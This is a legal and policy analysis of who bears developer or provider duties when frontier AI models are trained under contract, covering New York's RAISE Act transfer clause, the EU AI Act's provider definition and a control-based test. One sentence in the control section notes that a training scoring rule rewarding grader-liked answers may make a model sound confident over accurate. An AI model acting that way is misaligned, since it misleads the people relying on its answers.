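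The original definition of a large developer ended with a clause on transfers of ownership. If a person later transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of those rights, the recipient became the large developer and had to meet the act's requirements "after such transfer". The New York State Senate's text of the first Assembly bill already contained this clause, and the version that passed kept it unchanged.

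A company receiving full rights to a model did not have to meet any test of size or spending. *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a large developer as a company that either spends $100 million on training compute or buys the full rights to the resulting model. A start-up that had never trained a model could therefore become a large developer by signing a contract for those rights. If it later sold all its rights, the clause would presumably apply again and move the duties to the buyer.

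The clause did not expressly release the seller, which still met the general definition of a large developer because it had trained a frontier model and spent the required amount. The better reading is that the buyer replaced the seller for the model it bought, because the clause made the buyer "the" large developer and the act imposed its deployment duties on "the large developer of such frontier model". The seller would have kept its duties for any other frontier models.

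Another reading is that the clause was aimed at universities. It directly followed a sentence exempting accredited universities engaged in academic research, and the law firm Baker McKenzie discusses both under the heading "Carveout". Legislators may have worried that a university would train a model under the exemption and sell it to a company that had trained nothing, leaving nobody responsible. The clause would have prevented that, but its wording covered a transfer by any "person", so a commercial contractor could use it too.

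Timing was a further difficulty, because the duties passed to the buyer only after the transfer, but the transfer itself made the model available to the buyer. The contractor was still the large developer just before delivery, so it seemingly had to meet the deployment requirements first. The clause would have relieved it of later duties, such as reporting safety incidents and reviewing the safety protocol each year. A contractor could argue that the clause was meant to leave all these duties to the buyer, but the words "after such transfer" make that argument difficult.

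The parties would also have had to plan for the test records. The act required the large developer to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep the records while the model was deployed and for five years afterward. In contract training, the contractor holds those records at first, so a client taking over the duties would have needed the records along with the weights.

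### How the clause would treat Cases 3 and 4

Small differences in the contract would have changed who was responsible under the clause.

| What the contractor keeps | Do the duties pass to the client? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, with all copies deleted (Case 3) | Yes |
| A backup copy that it may not use | Probably |
| Ownership, with an exclusive licence for the client | No |
| A right to train its next model from the weights | No |
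| A right to forbid resale | No |

An exclusive licence is the hardest case to decide. It can give the client every practical benefit of ownership, including a promise that the contractor won't use the model, and the federal Copyright Act counts it as a transfer of copyright ownership. But the contractor, as licensor, normally keeps some rights, such as the right to end the licence if the client stops paying. A contractor that keeps any rights remains the large developer, even if it never expects to use the model again.

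The result is the opposite if the contractor keeps a backup copy but no intellectual property rights. The duties then pass to the client, even if the contractor has every weight and the hardware to run them. Permission to store a copy might itself count as a right, but the parties could address this by having the contractor assign everything to the client, which would then grant a storage licence as the new owner. Strictly speaking, the licence would be a new right, not one the contractor had kept.

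A contractor could use the same technique to obtain much broader rights, for example by assigning the whole model on Monday and receiving a permanent licence on Tuesday to run it for its own customers. The clause had no rule against splitting the deal this way, but a court would probably treat the two agreements as one transaction, particularly if the parties negotiated them together.

A right to train on the results can cover several things. If it lets the contractor use the delivered weights as the starting point for the next client's model, it is a right in the model, so keeping it defeats the transfer. The contractor does not need rights in the model to reuse general knowledge its engineers gained on the project, such as which mixture of data works best. Answers that the model produced during testing are a less clear case. The contractor could use them to train a similar model, but it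 is doubtful whether rights in a model extend to everything the model produces.

The condition about resale could have discouraged contractors from guarding against misuse. If a contractor forbade the client to sell the weights to certain buyers, the client would not receive the full right to resell, and the contractor would remain responsible. A contractor that allowed unrestricted resale could escape that responsibility.

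The word "subsequently" also caused a problem. Many development contracts provide that the client owns the work as soon as it is created. If the client owned the weights from the first training step, the contractor never had any rights to transfer later, so on a strict reading the clause would not apply. The contractor would then be the large developer of a model it had never owned. A court would have good reason to avoid this result, because the case for holding the client responsible is at least as strong when it owns the weights from the start as when it buys them after training.

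### What survived the 2026 amendment

The amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, no longer contains the transfer clause. The amending bill published by the New York State Senate repeals the whole original article, and its new definitions contain no rule about transferring rights. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the bill was introduced on 6 January and finally passed the legislature on 11 March, and Governor Hochul signed it on 27 March. Baker McKenzie had calculated that the original act would take effect on 19 March, 90 days after the first signature. On those dates alone, the clause might have been in effect for eight days, depending on how the amendment treats the interval.

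Without the clause, assigning title doesn't make the buyer a developer or stop the seller from being one. In Case 3, the contractor is still a company that has trained a frontier model, whatever rights it gives up. The same is true in every version of Case 4. The client is a developer only if it initiated or took part in the training.

The amended act therefore has a gap that the old clause would have filled. Suppose a contractor trains a frontier model with its own money and sells all the rights to an investment firm. The contractor owes a report when it delivers the model. The firm did not train the model or initiate its training, so it can open the model to the public without its own transparency report. The contractor's report may contain little about the firm's plans, and the contractor cannot control what the firm does with the model. If the firm bought the whole contractor instead,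 the company that trained the model would still exist and would still be its developer.

New York's new article still uses ownership for one purpose. A large frontier developer must renew its disclosure statement every two years, when the information in it materially changes, or when "ownership of the frontier model" changes. IRMI lists the same three triggers. The provision makes most sense if a company can still be a large frontier developer after selling its model, since otherwise the seller would have nothing to renew. This is some evidence that the article does not use ownership to decide who the developer is.

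The renewed statement might not identify the new owner. The act requires the statement to give the developer's name, addresses, contacts and principal shareholders, but not the owner of each model. The state office that will administer the act can require additional information, so it could require developers to name each model's owner. The act also doesn't define "ownership", so the office may have to decide whether an exclusive licence is a transfer that requires renewal.

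Federal policy could displace the state definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine says the California and New York laws may be prime targets for challenges under a presidential order against burdensome state AI rules. In a policy framework, the White House has also called for federal law to override state laws that regulate AI development. A definition based on who trained a model seems particularly exposed to such an override, though neither the order nor the framework repeals the state laws by itself.

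### Why ownership of weights is uncertain

A rule based on title depends on being able to tell who owns the weights. The law has settled what it means to own a house or a share in a company and how to transfer that ownership, but a contract may assign "all intellectual property rights" in weights without anyone knowing which rights exist.

Copyright is the most doubtful basis for owning model weights. US copyright protects original works by human authors, but an optimisation program, not the developer, sets the value of each weight by reducing errors over the training data. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), the Supreme Court held that labour alone does not make a work original, so an expensive training run does not by itself make the weights original. The Copyright Act also excludes methods and systems from protection, and a set of weights may be closer to the working part of a machine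 than to a written work.

The opposing argument is that people shape the weights through many creative choices, such as selecting and arranging the data, designing the model's structure and deciding which answers to reward. Similarly, a photographer can own the copyright in a picture even though the camera records each point of light. But the photographer can usually foresee how the picture will look, whereas a developer can't foresee the values of a trillion weights. A copyright claim to the training code is much safer than one to the weights, though owning the code does not necessarily mean owning the weights it produces.

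If copyright protects model weights, paying a contractor to train them does not generally make the client the copyright owner under US law. The Copyright Act treats a commissioned work as the client's from the start only in certain listed categories, and software is not one of them. The contractor can assign the copyright to the client, but only in a signed written document. A client with only an invoice and a delivery note may have a licence to use the model while the contractor still owns any copyright in the weights.

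Companies therefore rely heavily on trade secrets and contracts. The original RAISE Act defines a trade secret in the usual way, as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its holder makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. Unpublished weights fit this definition well. But trade secret law protects against improper acquisition, use and disclosure, and several companies can lawfully know the same secret. Federal trade secret law even counts a licensee as an owner. After delivery in Case 4, the contractor and the client could both claim to be owners. If the client publishes the weights, the secret is lost, and a later buyer may receive very little that the law recognises as property.

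The contractor and the client can settle by contract who may use the model, who must delete it and who must keep it confidential, even if no copyright exists in it. These promises generally do not bind an outsider who obtains the weights and never agreed to them. A regulator can therefore learn from the contract what the two companies promised each other, but not whether either holds a title that is good against everyone.

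Different parts of one working model can also have different owners. The contractor may start from a base model it already owns and train a small addition for the client, often called an adapter. For one table of weights W, the adapted model uses W + BA, where B and A are two much smaller tables. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain 320,000 numbers, or 0.32% as many. A client that owns B and A outright may still need permission to use W before it can run the model.

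The contractor can add BA into W and deliver a single table, but the legal rights in the two remain separate. If a third company owns the base model, the contractor cannot assign it. Under New York's old clause, a client could have paid for a complete model and received every right the contractor had without getting full rights in the model. The contractor would then have remained the large developer because the third company owned the base model.

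### Title as the test of responsibility

Despite these problems, a test based on title has advantages over one based on training. The main advantage is certainty, because an assignment is a dated document that the parties can show to a regulator, while deciding who "initiated the training" may require an inquiry into emails and design meetings. A title test also makes only one company responsible at a time. The parties know before they sign who will have to keep the safety protocol and report incidents, and they can include the cost in the price.

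It can also put the duties on the company best able to carry them out. After a true handover, only the client can decide who may use the model or withdraw it. Holding the contractor responsible indefinitely for a model it no longer has would not make the model safer, and it would discourage companies from offering contract training.

However, the client may be badly prepared for the role. A company that buys a model because it lacks engineers may be unable to evaluate dangerous capabilities or notice that someone has copied the weights. The contractor's knowledge of the model also takes much longer to transfer than title does. The original New York clause did not require the contractor to deliver its test results or help the client with its new duties.

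Parties can also easily arrange title on paper. A contractor could assign a model to a company with no staff or assets, which would then become solely responsible. A client could avoid the duties by leaving the contractor with one trivial right, such as permission to use the model for a yearly research paper. The earlier Senate print offered some protection against such arrangements. It would have voided certain contracts that shifted liability to users of a developer's products, and directed courts to disregard corporate structures that affiliates had designed to avoid liability. These rules would not have covered every sham sale between unrelated companies. The version that passed omitted them but kept the transfer clause.

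The strongest objection is that title doesn't show who has the weights. A thief can still steal the model from a contractor that has no rights to it but has a forgotten backup, and a contractor that breaks its promise can still run the model. The owner may not know the extra copy exists. A legislature that wanted to revive the transfer clause could require the contractor to delete its copies, give up its access and hand over its test records before the duties pass to the recipient. It could also require the recipient to have the staff and authority to manage the model, so title would be only one part of a test of control.

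## Placing a model on the EU market when it was built for a client

A company that trains a frontier model for a client is a frontier developer in California and New York, even after it hands over all copies of the model and all rights to it. The EU AI Act instead places its duties on the provider of a general-purpose AI model. A company can train an entire model without becoming its provider, because that status depends on who first supplies the model in the EU and under whose name.

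### The definition of a provider

Article 3(3) of the Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark. Article 3(9) defines placing on the market as the first "making available" of the model on the Union market. Article 3(10) defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reproduce these definitions and explain how the Commission interprets them.

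Under the words "has developed", a client that orders a model can be its provider even if it never touches the training code. This does not depend on whether the client "initiated" the training run, a question the US state laws leave open. A contractor that trains a model but never places it on the market has no provider duties.

The definition sets no minimum revenue and applies to companies anywhere in the world. A provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing a model on the EU market.

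The Act also covers much smaller models than the state laws do. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The models in the four cases took at least ten times that many, so their providers would have the heavier duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

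The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission alone enforces these duties, and it has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. The Commission published the *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025 and has promised to review them in light of enforcement experience and court rulings. It may amend or withdraw them, so a company that relies on a particular paragraph should check that it is still current.

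### Acts that place a model on the market

According to the European Commission, a company places a general-purpose model on the market when it does any of the following for the first time in the EU:

- offers the model in a software library or package
- opens it to customers through a programming interface
- uploads it to a public repository for download
- supplies a physical copy
- offers it through a cloud computing service
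- copies it onto a customer's own infrastructure
- builds it into a chatbot with a web interface
- builds it into a mobile application sold through app stores
- uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU

The sixth item describes the handover in Cases 3 and 4 almost exactly. The interface and cloud items cover the lab in Case 2, which hosts the model for its customer, and the lab in Case 1 once it opens its finished model to users. The customer in Case 2 becomes a provider only if its changes to the model count as very substantial. In the Commission's view, that normally requires more than a third as much compute as the original training.

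A company that only hosts someone else's model is not the provider. In the Commission's example, a company develops a model and uploads it to an online repository run by another company, and the developer is the provider. The company running the repository has neither developed the model nor had it developed, so it doesn't meet the first condition. By the same reasoning, a cloud company that runs a lab's model for the lab's customers should not count as the provider.

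It is less certain who the provider is when a consortium has a model developed and places it on the market. The Commission usually treats the consortium's coordinator as the provider, although the consortium itself may be the provider instead. If four hospital groups pool their records, hire a contractor to train a medical model and let one of the four manage the project, the managing group is probably the provider. All four have paid for the model, so their agreement should state who will keep the documentation and who will pay any fine.

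### Use inside the client's own business

The last item on the list goes further than the US state laws, under which a lab does not deploy a model by using it internally. Suppose the client in Case 3 is an insurer that lets the model decide which claims to pay. The insurer never offers the model to anyone, but those decisions affect the rights of people in the EU. In the Commission's view, the insurer has placed the model on the market. It probably would not have done so if its staff used the model only to summarise meetings.

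The Commission relies here on recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act. The recital exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to what it sells and do not affect people's rights. Under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. An insurer with a model of frontier size therefore can't safely rely on the exemption, even if it uses the model only for meeting notes.

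This interpretation is hard to reconcile with the definition of making available, because a company that keeps a model to itself does not supply it to anyone. General EU product law mostly conflicts with it too. The Commission asks readers to interpret the list above in line with the *Blue Guide*, its handbook on that law. Under the Blue Guide, a company that manufactures a product for its own use does not place it on the market, unless the law in question covers own use. IBF Solutions, a firm that advises manufacturers on product compliance, describes the same exemption under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products.

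However, the Blue Guide is not entirely consistent. In one of its examples, a computer manufacturer places its own machines on the market by supplying them to its employees. The law firm Cooley (2022) noted that this appears to conflict with the exemption for own use. The Commission therefore has some support for its broad reading, mainly from the recital. But a recital can't override the definitions, and a court might prefer their narrower wording.

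### Whether the client or the contractor is the provider

Two paragraphs of the guidelines seem to differ on who the provider is when a model is trained under contract. Under paragraph 51, company A is the provider if it has company B develop a model on its behalf and then places that model on the market. Under paragraph 57, an upstream company is the provider if it develops a model, or has one developed, and makes it available for the first time to a downstream company on the Union market. The downstream company may then be responsible only for the AI system it builds with the model, such as a chatbot.

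Case 3 seems to fit both paragraph 51 and paragraph 57. Suppose the contractor copies the finished weights onto the client's servers in Dublin, and three months later the client opens a chatbot to the public. Under paragraph 51, the client is the provider because it ordered the model and launched it. But the contractor made the first supply when it delivered the weights, so under paragraph 57 the contractor appears to be the provider.

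The contractor and the client probably cannot both be providers of the same model, because only the first supply counts as placing it on the market. If delivery to the client was the first supply, the client's later launch did not place the model on the market. If delivery did not count as a supply, the contractor never placed the model on the market. US state law, by contrast, can treat two companies as developers of one model.

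Whether delivery to the client places a model on the market can also change the compliance deadline. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If the contractor delivered the weights in June 2025 and the client launched its chatbot in October 2025, the extra time is available only if delivery placed the model on the market. The client can't claim to be the provider rather than the second supplier and also rely on the June date.

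The argument that the contractor places the model on the market rests mainly on the literal wording of the rules. The contractor supplies the weights for use in the course of business by copying them onto a customer's infrastructure, which the Commission lists as an example of placing a model on the market. The contractor also knows far more about the training than the client does, and most of the required documentation is about training.

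The argument for the client is stronger. Paragraph 57's description of the *upstream* company includes companies that have a model developed for them, so it covers the client. The downstream companies are then the client's customers, and the client develops the model through the contractor. This reading makes the two paragraphs consistent, whereas the literal reading would leave paragraph 51's example with very little to cover, because almost every contractor has to deliver the model before its client can sell it.

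Other parts of the guidelines also attribute a contractor's work to the company it works for. The European Commission counts later development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's life cycle, and it distinguishes companies that modify a model independently from those acting for the original provider. Paragraph 57 also appears in a discussion of models that one company builds into another's AI system, where the typical example is a lab that sells application makers access to its own model rather than a contractor filling an order.

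A lab could try to exploit this reading by presenting an ordinary sale as a commission. For example, it might finish most of a model, sign a "development agreement" with its first customer and deliver it a month later. A regulator should not rely on what the contract is called. It could ask whether training began before the order, whether the client set the model's purpose and requirements, and whether the lab was free to offer the same model to others.

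### Models sold under the client's brand

Article 3(3) also requires the provider to place the model on the market under its own name. A contractor does not obviously meet this condition if it delivers unnamed weights to a client that then names the model and sells it. In most ordinary contracts, the name on the model and the party on whose behalf it was made determine who the provider is.

| What happens in the EU | Probable provider |
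|---|---|
| A client orders a model and sells it under its own brand (Case 3 or 4) | The client |
| A client orders a model and uses it for essential internal work | The client |
| A client orders a model and uses it only for minor internal work | Unclear, possibly the contractor |
| A client puts its brand on a model that the contractor already sells in the EU | The contractor |
| A client buys a finished, unreleased model and sells it under its own brand | Unclear, more likely the contractor |

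In the third row, the client has not placed the model on the market unless the recital's sentence on systemic risk means that it has. The contractor has supplied a model for use, but on the client's behalf. If the contractor delivered it as one of its own named products, the Commission could reasonably treat it as the provider. If the model has no name outside the client's offices, neither company clearly meets both conditions.

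The fourth row is easier because the contractor developed the model for itself and made the first supply under its own name. A client that later relabels the model is therefore not making a first supply. The AI Act has a special rule for companies that put their own name on someone else's high-risk AI system, but no matching rule for general-purpose models.

In the last row, the client bought a model that already existed, so it did not have the model developed. The contractor developed the model and was the first to supply it, but perhaps not under its own name. The Commission would probably apply paragraph 57 and treat the contractor as the provider, because otherwise the model would have no provider. The contractor could still argue that guidance can't remove a condition that legislators wrote into the definition.

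### What EU product law adds

The AI Act borrowed its vocabulary from laws on machines, toys and medical devices, so the Blue Guide to those laws is relevant here. The guide defines a manufacturer much as the Act defines a provider, as a company that makes a product or has it made and markets it under its own name. If a retailer has a factory make kettles and sells them under its own brand, the retailer is the manufacturer, even if the factory designed them. This supports treating the client as the provider in Cases 3 and 4.

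Under the Blue Guide, making a product available involves an offer or agreement to transfer ownership, possession or some other right in it after manufacture. Sale, loan, hire, leasing and gift all qualify, and no physical handover is needed. A footnote excludes transfers of intellectual property rights, so if the weights are already on the client's servers, assigning the copyright to the client a year later would not be a new supply.

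The rights a contractor keeps therefore matter much less here than they did under the transfer clause in New York's original RAISE Act. A contractor that delivers the weights and keeps a licence has made the same delivery as one that gives up all its rights, so Cases 3 and 4 have the same answer on the day of delivery.

The Blue Guide also explains that an agreement to manufacture a product later does not place it on the market, because the product doesn't exist yet. In one example, an EU customer orders a machine from a catalogue on 1 April. The manufacturer builds it in China and places it on the market when it ships the machine on 1 June. A contractor's opponent could cite this example to show that delivering a product to the person who ordered it can be a first supply. But the customer in the example is an end user of the manufacturer's own product, so the example fits a client that orders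 a model for its own staff better than one that will sell it under its own brand.

Under the Blue Guide, a manufacturer that subcontracts production can't shift its responsibility to the subcontractor. It must keep overall control of the product and obtain all the information it needs to meet its duties. A client in Case 3 would have to do much the same. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, its training process and data, and the computing resources and energy used. The contractor chooses or measures nearly all of this, and may regard some of it, such as the training data mixture, as its most valuable secret. A client whose contract gives it no right to these records may be unable to comply later.

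The client needs some of the information before training starts. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission expects companies to estimate the figure before the main training run, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. A client that leaves the size of the run to its contractor may avoid being a developer under the state laws, but it may miss the EU notification deadline.

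### Where product concepts fit weights poorly

Product law distinguishes between an individual item and its type. Each toaster is placed on the market once, and a new toaster of the same type is placed separately. Model weights don't divide into individual items in this way, because every copy is identical and making another costs almost nothing.

This creates a difficulty in Case 4. Suppose the client launches the model in the EU, and a year later the contractor sells its retained copy to other European customers under its own name. If each copy is a separate product, the contractor makes a first supply of its copy and becomes a provider. If all the copies are one model, the client has already made the only first supply, and the contractor can sell the model without provider duties. On that second reading, if the contractor had sold its copy before the client's launch, the contractor would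 have the provider duties and the client would not.

Recent guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act supports treating all the copies as one. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of that guidance, explains that a company places software on the market when it first supplies a finished version, and that later downloads of the same version are not new placings. The Commission's AI guidelines likewise treat a model as the same model throughout its life. But this approach would leave the client responsible for a model that the contractor is selling to customers the client has never met. It would be better to make the contractor the provider for its own sales, although the text of the AI Act offers no clear way to do this. The companies can reduce the problem by agreeing that each will document and report on the versions it sells.

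Product law also assumes that manufacture ends before supply begins, although labs often keep training a model after its release. In the Commission's view, a model's life cycle runs from the start of the main pre-training run through its availability and use. The assumption still helps a contractor that lets its client try a checkpoint, because under the Blue Guide, transferring a pre-production unit for testing does not place it on the market. The contractor can also rely on the Act's own definition, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Neither argument is convincing once the client puts the checkpoint into a commercial product.

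Access through an interface is the hardest arrangement to describe as a transfer of possession, because the customer receives no copy of the model and no right in the weights. Orrick reports that software running remotely usually falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The AI Act reaches the opposite result because recital 97 lists programming interfaces among the ways to place a model on the market. Where the AI Act's text differs from product law, the Act has to take precedence.

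The Blue Guide has limited authority. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that it isn't binding and described the June 2022 edition as the latest. The law firm Noerr argues that the Commission sometimes claims legislative powers it does not have, for example when it interprets "placing on the market" for online trade. An interpretation of the AI Act that relies on the Blue Guide is therefore a non-binding text based on another non-binding text.

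### Models first supplied outside the EU

Many training contracts will be between two companies outside the EU, and the model may reach Europe only later. Suppose a contractor in California builds a model on its own initiative and delivers it to a software company in Texas, which builds it into an accounting assistant and sells the assistant in France. The European Commission's view is that the model is placed on the EU market when the assistant is, and that the contractor is the model's provider even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

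The contractor can avoid this by excluding distribution and use of the model on the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for that market. If the software company sells the assistant in France anyway, the company becomes the model's provider.

The guidelines do not prescribe a form for the exclusion. An express ban in a signed contract should be enough, but a general statement that the model "is designed for US users" probably would not be. A ban is less convincing if the contractor knows that the buyer's whole business is in Europe, or helps the buyer translate the product into French. The Commission asks only whether the upstream company has excluded the EU, but a regulator with such evidence could conclude that the exclusion was not genuine.

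Shifting the duties to the buyer is hard to derive from the Act. Article 3(3) requires a provider to develop a model or have it developed, and the software company in Texas did neither. The Commission justifies the rule on practical grounds, as a way to ensure that every general-purpose model used in the EU complies. Without the rule, an exclusion clause could leave a model in use across Europe with no provider. A court might accept that reason or hold that only legislators can fill the gap. The buyer would also struggle to comply, since it would have to summarise training data it has never seen.

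A contractor in Case 3 needs the exclusion less, because a client that orders a model and sells it in Europe already meets the definition. The exclusion is still an easy precaution when the client has no plans to sell there. If the client does plan to, the exclusion would defeat the purpose of the contract, and the parties would do better to record that the contractor is working on the client's behalf.

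The exclusion helps little when the first supply takes place inside the EU, because paragraph 57 has no such exception. But under a separate rule in the Blue Guide, supplying something in the EU so that the final product can go to a market outside it does not count as making it available on the EU market. A contractor in Paris that trains a model for a Canadian client, for use only in Canada, has therefore probably not placed it on the EU market.

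### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine is therefore €15 million for any provider with turnover below €500 million. California exempts small developers from its fine for a missing report, so a small company faces a much larger potential penalty in the EU if it qualifies as a provider.

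The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information within the month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, from the Swiss financial site cash.ch, names OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the Commission contacted.

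In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which notes that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing. None of these accounts mentions a fine or a decision on who provides a commissioned model. A company that builds an AI system on someone else's model can also complain to the Commission that the model's provider has broken the rules, as described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A client unhappy with its contractor's documentation could file such a complaint, but the Commission might answer that the client is the provider.

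Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). If the client is the provider, the Commission would address such an order to the client. In Case 3, the client can shut down its own service and knows of no other authorised copy. In Case 4, the contractor also has an authorised copy, which the client can withdraw only if their contract allows it.

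## Control over the model as a test of responsibility

The EU rules could make a client responsible for copies of the model that only its contractor can withdraw. A test based on control would instead make the company responsible if it had both the practical ability and the legal authority to decide how the model is trained, changed, supplied and shut down. Neither the state laws nor the EU AI Act defines a developer or provider this way, but a 2025 draft federal statute partly does.

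### The powers that make up control

Control over a model consists of at least five powers, and different companies can hold them.

Setting the training objectives means deciding what training should reward. A client may want a model that gives accurate tax advice, but engineers must turn that goal into a scoring rule that software can apply to millions of answers. If the rule rewards answers that graders like, the model may learn to sound confident instead of being accurate. In contract training, the client usually chooses the purpose and the contractor writes the scoring rule, so both have some control over the objectives. Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, starts with the objective when tracing who is responsible for harm, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*. He then looks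 at training, deployment, the user's instructions and care after deployment.

Changing the weights requires a copy of them, engineers and computing power. Deciding who gets access includes accepting customers, setting their terms and cutting them off. A company that hosts a model can shut down its own service in minutes, but it can't shut down copies running elsewhere.

The table shows who has each power in the four cases. The Case 2 column follows the arrangement Qian and colleagues describe, and the other columns are inferences from the facts of each case.

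| Power | Case 1: rented compute | Case 2: fine-tuning through an interface | Case 3: full handover | Case 4: contractor keeps a copy or licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting objectives | Lab | Lab for the original model; customer, through its data, for the fine-tuning | Client for the purpose, contractor for the scoring rule | Same as Case 3 |
| Holding the weights | Lab, on the provider's machines | Lab | Contractor, then client | Client, and contractor if it keeps a copy |
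| Changing the weights | Lab | Lab, using the customer's data | Contractor, then client | Client for its own copy; contractor for any copy it keeps |
| Deciding who gets access | Lab | Lab; customer for its own users, within the lab's terms | Client after delivery | Client, and contractor if its licence allows |
| Shutting the model down | Lab; the provider can stop its machines | Lab | Client after delivery | Each company for its own copy only |

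In Case 3, the client ends up with both title and nearly all the control. In Case 4, the contractor may be able to run the model without having the right to, as when it has a backup copy that it may not use. It may also have a licence to run the model but no copy, in which case it can't do so until the client sends it the weights.

### Control in Dean Ball's draft statute

Dean W. Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* is a draft federal statute that Congress has not enacted. It uses control both in its definition of a developer and in a separate concept, "material control".

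Under the draft, a developer is a person who "determines training or fine-tuning objectives" and also performs or directs the training, fine-tuning or release of a model. Directing release includes deciding whether, when and how to make the model or its weights available. A company that fine-tunes an existing model is the developer of the fine-tuned version.

Ball's draft definition is narrower in one respect than California's, which covers anyone who has trained a frontier model. Under the draft, a contractor that only carries out a client's detailed training plan is not a developer, because it performs the training but does not determine the objectives. In Case 3, the contractor writes the scoring rule and runs the training, so it probably qualifies. The client directs the release, so it also qualifies if choosing the model's purpose counts as determining its objectives. If "objectives"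 means only the technical scoring rule, the contractor is the only developer. An investment firm that buys a finished model and opens it to the public directs the release but has not set any objectives, so the draft, like the state laws, does not cover it.

The draft's publication duties apply only to developers. A developer must publish a document describing its language model's intended behaviour if the model is designed mainly for children, or if the developer has at least 25 million monthly users and minors may foreseeably use its products. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in 36 months must publish a safety framework. Spending on contracted services counts, so paying for contract training could help put a client over the threshold. The framework must explain whether and how the developer can promptly shut down hosted copies.

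In a common-law suit over harm involving AI, the court "should consider" whether anyone exercised material control, along with how the model was distributed. A person has material control if they have both the "substantial technical and operational ability" and the legal authority to direct, manage or modify an AI system's operation. They must have had both in the specific context that caused the alleged harm.

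Material control has a limited role in the draft. It does not trigger the publication duties, create a new right to sue, provide a defence, create a presumption that a company is liable, or change who has to prove what. A court could find that a contractor had material control and still dismiss the suit because the contractor had taken reasonable care.

The wording also leaves it somewhat unclear how unused powers count. The definition refers to "possessing" ability and authority, while the instruction to courts concerns whether anyone "exercised" material control. A contractor that could have repaired a dangerous fault but did nothing had the power without obviously exercising it. A court should probably treat a decision not to act as relevant too, since it would be odd if doing nothing helped the contractor. The draft's rule against presumptions allows this.

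### Release as a matter of degree

A company's control over a model also changes with the kind of access it gives others. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places AI system releases on a six-level scale, based on systems announced between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders receive | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access | Keep every power |
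| Gradual or staged | Successive versions over a set period | Study risks between stages |
| Hosted | A simple interface for inputs and outputs | Revoke access |
| Cloud or programming interface | Queries, and sometimes fine-tuning | Track users and limit how much they use the model |
| Downloadable | The weights | Choose the first recipients, but not reliably track what they do |
| Fully open | The weights and all other components | Very little |

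OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. Stability AI also planned a staged release for its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but someone leaked the weights 12 days after hosted access began.

The scale is more precise than a yes-or-no definition of release, though it combines the number of recipients with the powers each one gets. For a test based on control, the powers matter more. A single client that receives the weights under a confidentiality agreement can run and change the model without the contractor's help, while a public chatbot may reach millions of people without letting any of them do so.

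*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release from access. Release makes part of a system available, while access also depends on whether people have the resources and skills to use it, and whether it is useful to them. A company may receive the weights of a large model but be unable to afford the hardware to run it. The paper estimates that running even a compressed version of Llama 3.1 405B, an openly downloadable model from Meta, takes at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which alone cost about $200,000.

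On their assumptions, the trillion-weight model described at the start would need about 30 such chips, which would cost $750,000 at $25,000 each. Its weights take up 2 terabytes, running it adds about 20% to the memory needed, and each chip has 80 gigabytes. A client that can't afford the chips can rent them, so being unable to buy them doesn't mean it lacks control. But a client with neither the hardware nor the engineers to run the model may depend on its contractor long after the handover.

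### The argument for a control test

The argument for basing responsibility on control has four premises:

1. The law imposes duties on AI companies in order to prevent or limit harm.
2. A duty does this only if the company that owes it can carry it out.
3. Carrying it out requires some of the five powers. A company can't repair a model that it can't change.
4. Regulators can find out which company has those powers.

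If all four are true, the duties should fall on the company with control.

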